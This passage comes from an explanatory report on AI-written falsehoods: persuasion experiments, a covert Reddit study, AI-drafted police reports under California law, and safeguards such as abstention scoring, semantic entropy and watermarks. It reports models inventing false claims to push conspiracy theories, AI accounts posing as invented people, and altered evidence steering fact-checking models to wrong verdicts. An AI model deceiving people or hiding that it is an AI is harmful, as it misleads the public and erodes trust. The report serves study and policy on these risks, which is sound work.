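Lying might help more when the conclusion is false, because less true evidence supports it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checking software classed about nine in ten of these as false. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

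| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only truthful arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

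With GPT-4o, the truthful side had no advantage until the researchers told the model to be truthful. That instruction greatly weakened the case for the theories but had little effect on the case against them. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o should have supported the theory, it did not, and often argued against it. In the rest, its effect was still only 64% of the standard model's.

The average number of relevant claims per conversation, counting both sides, hardly changed (12.6 without the instruction and 12.0 with it). So the invented claims probably helped by supporting the theories more directly than true ones could, rather than by increasing the number of claims. But models that made false claims more often were not always more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Gemini raised belief less. Even when told to be truthful, GPT-4o could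 mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

These results suggest that the benefit and the harm don't always rise and fall together. The ability to produce evidence quickly contributed to both, but one instruction reduced the harmful use and left the beneficial one almost intact. A deceiver would omit the instruction, so it protects people only if developers build something like it into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came close to this. When told to promote the theories, it usually argued against them or refused, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

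Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o without safeguards had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and used another conversation to rebut its false claims. Participants' belief in the theory ended 5.8 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, someone who uses a model to deceive people is unlikely to arrange a correction.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

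Unlike the participants in these experiments, the Reddit users in a University of Zurich study had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted model-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum's members in April 2025 and later released an archive of the comments.

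Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the people the accounts claimed to be: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 archived comments and found that about 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. A model labelled the comments, so the exact share is uncertain.

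Some comments also used personal details about the member they replied to. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the researchers used AI to infer people's age, race, gender, location and political beliefs from their earlier posts.

Forum members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the accounts received 137. The Decoder reports that the tailored comments succeeded 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human users. The researchers described their results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), but dropped the study after the backlash.

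Critics objected to the lack of consent, the false identities and the profiling. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also said they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied, as quoted by Willison, that such research does not require "non-consenting human subjects". OpenAI, for example, had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The university gave the lead researcher a formal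 warning but declined to block publication, because it considered the risks minimal.

The results carry little weight for several reasons:

- The accounts' 137 deltas for 1,532 comments amount to about 9%, so the 18% figure probably covers only a small share of the comments.
- Ordinary users, some of whom may have put little effort into their replies, are an easier comparison than the trained debaters in the 2026 experiments.
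- A delta shows that somebody publicly credited an argument, in a forum meant for changing minds. It doesn't show that the new opinion lasted.
- Critics questioned whether the researchers could confirm that the members who replied were human.
- The archive doesn't record which version of the system wrote each comment, and it mixes arguments with invented life stories. Nobody can use it to work out which of the two persuaded people.

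### Influence operations and survey answers

People who run deceptive accounts for political or financial gain have no reason to reveal them afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing sources that include a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic, write that covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. They don't say how many people these operations reached or persuaded. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for deceptive activity, and note that such campaigns can fail to attract attention.

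One better-documented case used an imitated voice instead of text. Shao (2025), in *Beyond Misinformation*, describes a January 2024 phone call in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant was behind the call, which required a way to distribute the message as well as a way to produce it.

Machine-written survey answers mislead researchers. A model can choose from a list of answers and write a plausible reason for each choice, and people paid for each completed survey have a motive to use one. Checks for careless or contradictory answers may not catch a model that answers consistently as one invented person. It is uncertain how many survey answers come from models. Government bodies that invite comments on a proposed rule face a similar problem, since a hundred differently worded letters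 may all come from one person.

AI-generated text from participants could also affect research on persuasion, which often recruits from paid online panels. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep such text out of the conversations, though a participant could still have retyped a chatbot's reply.

### Altered evidence and automated fact-checkers

Models can also help check claims, but a deceiver may tamper with the evidence they use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with a fact-checking article from which software had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Shah damaged the articles in different ways and measured how often the models still recognised false claims.

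Llama 3.1 8B was right 80% of the time with intact English articles. Deleting some of the most relevant sentences lowered its accuracy to 56%. Misleading edits to such sentences, at the same level of severity, lowered it to 22%, and more extensive edits lowered it to 17%. In German, the lighter misleading edits lowered accuracy from 71% to 31%, but replacing some sentences with unrelated ones lowered it only to 67%.

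When evidence is missing, a model can answer that it doesn't have enough, but altered evidence may lead it to the wrong verdict. Shah's scoring counts both answers as errors, although a wrong verdict would probably do more harm.

The models had instructions to base their explanations on the articles, so comparing an answer with its source won't reveal the error, just as it won't when a letter copies a false diagnosis from a patient's record. Retrieval-augmented generation has the same weakness whenever the documents it fetches are unreliable.

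The accuracy figures are weak evidence about fact-checking in general. Nearly all the English claims were false, and only a verdict of "refuted" counted as correct, so a program that rejected every claim would have scored almost perfectly. The drop in accuracy after the edits is more informative. Both models were also old and small by late 2026, and a stronger one might detect when an article contradicts what it learned in training.

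### Distribution, demand and real elections

Sceptics doubt that making falsehoods easier to write will do much harm, because the difficulty of writing them was never the main obstacle. False text was already plentiful, and a campaign still has to reach people and find some willing to believe it. Shao similarly distinguishes the supply of misinformation from the demand for it, which depends partly on people's biases and their trust in institutions. Language models mainly increase the supply.

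Some experimental evidence supports the sceptics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Among 5,267 people, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the adverts, even though a conversation requires much more from a voter than a short video does.

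A campaign's reach can matter more than how strongly it affects each person. Suppose a chatbot changes the votes of 3% of the people who talk to it, and an advert changes the votes of 0.5% of those who see it. If 10,000 people talk to the chatbot and 600,000 see the advert, the chatbot changes 300 votes and the advert changes 3,000. The 2026 persuasion experiments also paid people for their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters may want to talk for that long in their own time.

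The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

People may also hesitate to repeat what a model has persuaded them to believe. Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 of their participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, the share rose by no more than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The study measured only intentions to post, because the researchers didn't want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

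The sceptics' argument is weaker for conversations than for articles. One person can write a false article for thousands of readers, but can talk to only a few people at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A model removes most of that cost and may also be more persuasive, which could help scammers. In one test, participants could give a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

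Companies whose chatbots people already use can also reach an audience more easily. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a developer trained its model to favour one side, few users would have a long conversation with a neutral model to compare it with.

There is much less evidence about real elections. These experiments measured opinions, candidate preferences, sharing intentions and small donations, but not votes. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so even a small additional effect could decide a close race. But real voters also hear opposing messages and can ignore a chatbot.

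Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. A covert campaign would hide this and might be more effective, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Secrecy would also make the effect harder to measure, because researchers would need to know which voters had talked to the chatbot and compare them with similar voters who had not.

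## Police reports: California's law on disclosure and kept drafts

Undisclosed AI text can also cause harm when nobody means to deceive, as when police officers use a language model to draft reports. In May 2025, Utah began requiring officers to disclose this use, and California did the same in January 2026. California's law, Senate Bill 524, also requires police to keep the model's first draft, so that there is evidence of any unannounced changes.

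### From a body camera to a report

The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest.
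3. The officer can type or dictate extra details.
4. The model writes a narrative from the transcript and these details, leaving bracketed gaps where information is missing.
5. The officer edits the narrative, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or pastes it into another records system.

Draft One does not process the video, so it can pick up a gesture only if somebody mentions it. It can also treat background noise as part of the incident. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), software in Heber City, Utah, generated a report that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby. That error was obvious, but a crime drama could have produced a plausible one.

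By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and arrests, though police departments can change this. They can also require officers to alter between 10% and 40% of the words, or have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about highly trained squirrels, that officers must delete. These settings might stop an officer from submitting an unread draft. But moving words around counts as altering them, and an officer can delete the absurd sentences without checking the rest of the draft against the recording.

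### Why errors in reports matter

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges. Reports also influence pretrial detention and sentencing, according to Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. More than 95% of cases end in plea bargains, so a court may never compare the report with the recording. When a case does go to trial, the officer typically rereads the report to remember what happened months earlier.

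Officers can't be relied on to catch the errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. In one assault case, the model received the information that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but wrote that the victim had refused to go. Experienced officers with no training in editing AI text then corrected prepared reports containing errors, as an exercise rather than in a real case. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife.

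In a 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, reports that the senior officers could not identify those 20 but rated them less accurate than the others. The difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th.

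These ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many errors they contained. Accuracy was one of five ratings, and its p-value was 0.038. If AI made no difference, at least one of five independent ratings would have a p-value that low about 18% of the time. Neither study shows what share of AI-drafted reports contain a false statement.

### Drafts that disappeared

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One did not save its drafts. Once an officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window, the original was gone, and there was no record of which words came from the model.

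Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to save every version. An Axon product manager had told a panel that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon representative argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. But Draft One generates the first version of a narrative, which an officer using a word processor would write personally.

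Draft One's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable, but the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 by searching for the disclosure it required in each one.

In a written reply to questions about Draft One, Axon said that safeguards make its use "visible at every stage". The logs partly support this, because they can show that an officer used the software, but no one could use them to tell whether the model or the officer wrote a false sentence.

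### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which it created, has six main provisions.

**Notice.** A report written fully or partly with AI must name every AI program used and prominently state that AI was involved. The notice can appear on each page or within the body of the text. It doesn't have to identify which parts the AI wrote.

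The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they have reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct". Axon's default acknowledgement is weaker because the officer confirms that the report matches their recollection, but departments can change the wording. An officer's signature, like a clinician's approval of a scribe's note, does not prove that anyone checked carefully.

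**First draft.** The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.

For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video and audio footage went into the report. The section does not require the trail to record edits or the agency to keep the footage itself.

Under California's law, only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence in the draft as the officer's own earlier account. But the law doesn't prevent the lawyer from using the draft to show what the software wrote.

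A vendor may use the information it receives from police only for the agency's purposes or under a court order. It may also access data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement", which could cover a good deal of product development.

The section applies to software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. This wording seems to exclude spell-checkers, which the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a police union group, had feared the law would cover. It may also exclude a report that an officer produces by typing notes into a general chatbot.

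### One draft, not all of them

The only draft that California's SB 524 requires police agencies to keep is the first, which it defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". LCW's *SB 524* (2025), a law firm's briefing for public agencies, tells them to retain every draft and record who made each change, but the enacted text requires neither.

The confusion probably comes from the bill's history. The original bill covered all drafts written before the final report, according to the California Legislature (2025). PORAC objected to the cost and lobbied for changes, and its president told the radio station KVPR that the final version was "significantly narrowed". California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, includes a supporters' letter that still mentioned a record of who had made changes, although the bill no longer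 required one.

Keeping one draft is enough if the officer generates a single narrative and edits it by hand. But Draft One users can ask for a longer or shorter version, add details, or discard the draft and try again. If a fabrication first appears in the second version, the law does not clearly require the agency to keep the draft that contains it. Axon's guide refers to keeping the "initial version" but does not explain what happens when there are several.

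### Tracing a false description

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) reports that a prototype described a woman in a witness statement as having average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview.

Suppose the same thing happens in a burglary case in California. The signed report states that a neighbour saw a man of average height with brown hair leave the house, but the recording contains no description. The police charge a man who fits the description in the report.

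Without the notice or the draft, the defence lawyer can still point out that the description is missing from the recording. The officer might reply that the neighbour gave it before the camera was on. The lawyer can't rule this out, and may not know that a language model helped write the report.

With the first draft, the lawyer can narrow down where the description came from:

| Where the description appears | Possible sources |
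|---|---|
| First draft and signed report | The model invented it or worked from a faulty transcript, or the officer supplied it before the model wrote the draft |
| Signed report only | The officer or another person added it while editing, or it came from a later AI version |

In the first case, the officer's notes could settle the question, but Axon does not store what officers type or dictate. Its log records whether they added anything, which the law does not require. If the log shows that the officer added nothing, and the description isn't in the report's other fields, the software is the most likely source. The lawyer can then challenge the officer's explanation that the neighbour gave the description off camera.

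If the description appears in the signed report but not in the draft, that suggests a person added it, though the officer may have remembered correctly. The audit trail may not show who made the edit, because the law requires it to name only the person who used the AI.

The lawyer also needs the recording. If the agency has deleted it, the brown hair will be in both the draft and the report, and the lawyer will have nothing to check them against.

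*From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, lists other information that a person needs to contest an AI-generated claim, including the exact part of the footage behind the claim, the version of the model and its error rates. California requires none of these. The paper notes that the police hold the footage and logs, while defendants see them only through disclosure. Section 13663 doesn't change that, since it gives defendants no new right to the draft. It also sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep it.

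### Utah's law and police use elsewhere

Utah's law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on any report created wholly or partly with it. The report's author must also certify that they checked it for accuracy. Under these rules, the lawyer in the burglary example would learn that AI was involved, but the police would not have to keep the draft. Utah's law is broader than California's in that it also covers law enforcement records other than police reports.

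A bill introduced in Utah in 2026 would add to what these policies must contain. Its text, published by the Utah Legislature, addresses agencies that do not use a particular software setting or that let employees turn it off. A software safeguard may do nothing if a department disables it, and Ferguson cites reporting that police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately turned off Draft One's default disclosures.

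Police in other states may have no such rules. According to SmarterArticles, three Wyoming departments were testing AI for reports and evidence in August 2026, but no state law specifically required them to disclose its use or keep the original draft. Prosecutors can also set their own limits. In King County, Washington, they refuse any narrative written with AI, after seeing an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

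### Compliance and product changes

While the bill was before the legislature, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon then scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets American agencies keep the original drafts, and its guide describes the settings. Axon also now offers a report on which officers have used Draft One. EFF had been unable to find such a report in the earlier documentation.

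The retention setting is off by default, so each agency in California has to turn it on. A second setting deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from. If an agency keeps reports longer than recordings, the second setting would delete drafts that the law requires the agency to keep, and Axon advises such agencies not to use it. Drafts can also disappear when an agency partially seals an incident and redacts the narrative, unless someone downloads them first.

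KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reported that Fresno's police already had a disclosure and an audit trail but were still working with Axon on storing the first draft. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has added the law's requirements to its manual. Neither example shows how consistently officers comply. The law has not deterred every department from considering the technology. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that San Diego's police asked for information about report-writing products in July 2026.

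### Costs and limits

Storing the drafts should cost very little. A long Draft One narrative has about 800 words, or roughly 5 kilobytes of plain text, so 100,000 of them would take up about half a gigabyte. A legislative committee estimated that adopting policies and making the software comply might cost California's roughly 600 agencies more than $150,000 in total, or about $250 each. Administrators also have to manage the settings and answer requests for drafts.

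Careful checking takes extra time, and Draft One may not save officers time even without it. In a study of police in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers finished reports no faster with the software, because they spent so long removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding missing facts. Techdirt, summarising an article in *Forbes*, reports that the department dropped the product in 2024.

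PORAC also argued that the notice would make reports look unreliable even when officers had used AI very little. This is a reasonable objection to the notice alone, because the notice is the same whether the model wrote one sentence or the whole report. The kept draft partly answers the objection, since an officer who rewrote most of the text can prove it by comparing the draft with the final report.

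The law does not require the software to meet an accuracy standard, or require officers to write down what they remember before reading the draft. An officer who reads in the draft that a suspect held a knife may come to remember a knife. Checking the kept draft later could show that the model supplied that detail, but it could not restore the officer's original memory.

Errors also stay hidden unless someone compares the report with its draft and the recording. Suppose 500 of a county's 10,000 AI-drafted reports contain a serious false statement, and defence lawyers check a random 1% of the reports this way. Even if they catch every error in the reports they check, they would expect to find only five of the 500.

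Police could find more by auditing the reports themselves. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the department in Boulder, Colorado, tried comparing AI-generated reports with video footage each month. A department could also use the first drafts to count the errors officers correct, as a hospital could with a scribe's drafts. California requires departments to keep the drafts but does not require such audits.

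## Safeguards in the model and on its output

California's law helps people trace an error after the software has written it. Four other proposals apply to the model or its output: rewarding a model for abstaining, checking whether its answers vary, restricting it to supplied claims, and marking its text as machine-written. The first three mainly address malfunction, and marking mainly addresses misuse.

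### Scoring that rewards "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues give a specific rule for deducting points for wrong answers. Each question comes with a confidence threshold, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model is more confident than that. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right:

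> expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it does better by abstaining. (The paper's text gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero has no penalty and is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

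A higher threshold also reduces the number of correct answers. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 500 of them, 60% on 300 and 20% on the other 200, and its confidence in each answer matches its chance of being right.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 695 | 305 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 655 | 145 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 475 | 25 | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 removes 280 wrong answers and 220 right ones. That is a good trade for someone who can't check the answers, but a poor one for someone who can do so in seconds.

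Some examinations already work this way, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise the ranking of models depends on how cautious each one is. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers carry no penalty. With a one-point penalty Carbon leads by 8 points, and with a three-point penalty by about 42. If the instructions stated the threshold, each model could adjust how often it answered.

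Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. The Artificial Analysis net score appears to deduct one point for each, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, and First Proof has introduced negative marks. It is less clear whether developers train their models on such scoring, or how much it has changed error and refusal rates. The leading net score has risen sharply, but either more knowledge or more caution could raise it. Claude Opus 5 improved its overall result while answering more often when uncertain, so a one-point penalty can still leave room for more guessing.

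A model may also abstain without following the threshold it was given, as the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) indicates for open models. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing for this by giving a model the same questions at several thresholds and comparing its accuracy and error rates.

The main weakness is that the rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model's confidence is 80% but it is right only 60% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75, for an estimated gain of 0.2 points per question and an actual loss of 0.6 on average.

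The rule also suits short questions better than long documents. A biography may contain 50 claims, and it is usually better to omit or hedge an uncertain one than to refuse the whole task. A police report can include a bracketed gap, as Draft One's narratives do. But when a model changes an amount while reformatting a ledger, there is no obvious place for an "I don't know".

### Comparing several answers

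When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai in three attempts, the disagreement was itself a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of warning into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
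2. Group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, because each implies the other. A language model makes these comparisons.
3. Measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The simplest version of the last step uses the share of answers in each group, p:

> semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If eight share one meaning and the other two share another, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Grouping by meaning matters because a model can word a correct answer in many ways, and a measure based on wording alone would count those differences as uncertainty.

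The researchers tested six open models on five sets of questions. For a right and a wrong answer chosen at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. For biographies, they split the text into separate claims and tested each with its own questions. The result supports the idea, but the models are now very old, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on the strongest models of late 2026.

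Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as producing one. A later method, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), avoids most of that computation by training a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer. Another approach is to ask related questions instead of repeating the original. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked models who wrote the references they had produced. The models tended to give inconsistent answers when the references were invented. This is a better test than Steven Schwartz's in *Mata*, when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

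None of these methods can detect an error that the model makes consistently. If its training text repeated a common misconception, all ten answers may contain it, and the semantic entropy would then be zero. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, 20 because the model is guessing and 10 because it learned something false. A detector that rejected only the 20 guesses would pass 80 answers, and 10 of those (12.5%) would still be wrong. Readers might trust these 10 wrong answers more because they had passed a check.

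Errors in the input cause the same problem. In the NHS record where "null demyelination" became a diagnosis, a scribe had dropped one word. If that happened during transcription, ten notes written from the same transcript could all contain the false diagnosis. Comparing repeated drafts would be more likely to expose a detail that the model made up while summarising, such as an exact date for pain that began "yesterday".

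High semantic entropy, a wide spread of meanings across a model's answers, is useful when a writer asks for five different story ideas, though it is a sign of guessing when the question is factual. The software therefore has to distinguish between the two kinds of task. This fits the idea that creativity and hallucination share a source, but a product could still run the check on factual questions and leave it off for fiction without making the model less inventive.

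### Restricting a model to supplied claims

When a model summarizes or rewrites a text, the source already contains the facts, and the model must be kept from changing them. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model is given a list of short statements and must write a text that adds nothing to them. The model must include every statement in the "full" version of the task, as in a rewrite, but may choose the relevant ones in the "partial" version, as in a summary.

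To score the result, GPT-4o mini splits the text into claims and checks each against the list. Precision is the share of claims in the text that the list supports, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the text. The full task uses F1, which combines the two. If a model receives 20 statements, includes 18 and adds two the list doesn't support, its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%.

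The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in two stages. They first gave it examples of texts that already kept closely to their lists. In the second stage, they deleted some statements from each list and had the model write a new text from what remained, which gave them two lists, each with a matching text. They then showed the model one of the lists and rewarded it for preferring the text that matched. The same detail could be right with one list and wrong with the other, so the model had to learn to follow the list rather than its own knowledge.

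On the full task, the average F1 rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, about level with GPT-4o's 90.5%. On the partial task, average precision rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. The trained model, PIC-LM, also followed other instructions about as well as before. This matters because a model could get a perfect score by copying the list and ignoring the request for a biography or a summary.

Even so, only 28.0% of its texts on the full task were perfect, in large part because of their length. The longest biographies had about 50 statements each. If a model handles each statement correctly 95% of the time, only 7.7% of such biographies will have no errors (0.95^50). PIC-LM's actual figure was 8.2%.

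The paper's abstract states that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs. That figure counts every text with an F1 below 100%, even if it only left something out, so the share containing an invented claim is probably lower. GPT-4o mini may also have misclassified some claims. All the comparison models were available by early 2025, so newer ones may be much better at this without special training.

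The method can improve factual accuracy if another source supplies good claims. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, PIC-LM gave 61.5% of the correct short answers to ambiguous questions, compared with 52.5% for the original Llama. In a process similar to Chain of Verification, a larger model drafted and checked claims about where people were born, and PIC-LM wrote the final answers. These had a factual precision of 86.0%, compared with 65.9% when the original Llama wrote them.

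Preparing the claims may be the hardest part in practice. The researchers' lists contain no contradictions, but real consultations often do, as when the clinician proposed a thumb spica and then chose a brace. A person or other software would have to resolve such contradictions before the model started writing.

The more serious weakness is that the model also follows false claims. One test used biographies of famous people with the wrong name swapped in, so that Oscar Wilde was described as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics.

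| F1 on biographies | Correct name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 23.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| PIC-LM | 96.0% | 81.0% |

Claude scored lowest largely because it refused to write things it recognised as false. (The paper's confidence interval for that score, 6% to 10%, doesn't match the 1.0%, but either would be the lowest.) On this test, refusing to spread a falsehood counts as a failure, and the model that complies most fully scores highest. Someone writing an alternative history would agree with that scoring, but a reader who came across the biography online would not.

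He and colleagues warn that PIC-LM is more likely than an ordinary model to produce false, toxic or harmful text when its input contains such material, and that it can bypass the refusals developers train into models. They argue that uncontrolled falsehoods are worse, because every claim PIC-LM makes can be traced to something the user supplied. This traceability helps a hospital that keeps its inputs, but readers of a false article normally don't see the input.

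This safeguard is dual-use. It would help both a doctor who needs a letter to match the record and a propagandist who wants a fluent article without stray claims that would expose it. It would also copy a false diagnosis from the record into the letter. The researchers suggest checking the model's input, which would address both problems but requires some way of knowing what is true.

### Watermarks and signed files

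A text watermark does not make false text less likely. It helps someone with the right key to detect that a model was involved in writing it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a simplified form, the method works like this:

1. The model calculates its usual probabilities for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "overcast" and "grey" 50% each.
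2. The software draws two candidates according to those probabilities. They may be the same word.
3. It uses a secret key and the last few words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
4. It writes the candidate with the higher score, and chooses at random if they tie.
5. To check a text later, a detector with the key recalculates the score of every word and takes the average.

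Over many sentences, "overcast" and "grey" still come up equally often, because the key favours each of them in about half of all contexts. But the chosen words score 1 more often than words in unmarked text, where about half do. If there were two equally likely candidates at every step, 62.5% of the words in marked text would score 1.

This difference is hard to see in a short passage. Among 20 such words, marked text would average 12.5 ones, but unmarked text would have 13 or more about 13% of the time. Among 200 words, marked text would average 125 ones, and unmarked text would have that many only about once in 4,000 tries. The real method runs many rounds of this contest for each word, which strengthens the signal, but real text also contains many places where the model has no choice of word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica".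 Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of the watermark than stories do.

Critics have argued that marking text by influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini users' ratings of marked and unmarked text. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

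A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not that it came up with the ideas or that they are false. For example, its accurate translation of a doctor's own letter would carry one. The absence of a watermark proves even less. A lie typed by hand would have none, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that heavily paraphrased text may carry no detectable mark. Text from another company's model would have a watermark with a different key or none.

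Few people can run the check. In early December 2026, Anthropic's watermark detector was in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and for some businesses with their own legal duties. A member of r/ChangeMyView who suspected that a comment was AI-generated could not have used it.

Claude attaches a different kind of mark, a signed note, to images and other supported files it produces. The note follows C2PA, an industry standard that camera makers also use. The signature depends on a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the signed content has changed since.

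Signed data is easier to verify than a watermark, but also easier to lose. A screenshot or a change of format can remove the signature, and text copied into an email no longer has it. A signature on a medical note could reveal that someone altered the note after the doctor approved it, but not that it already contained an invented allergy when the doctor signed.

### What EU law requires

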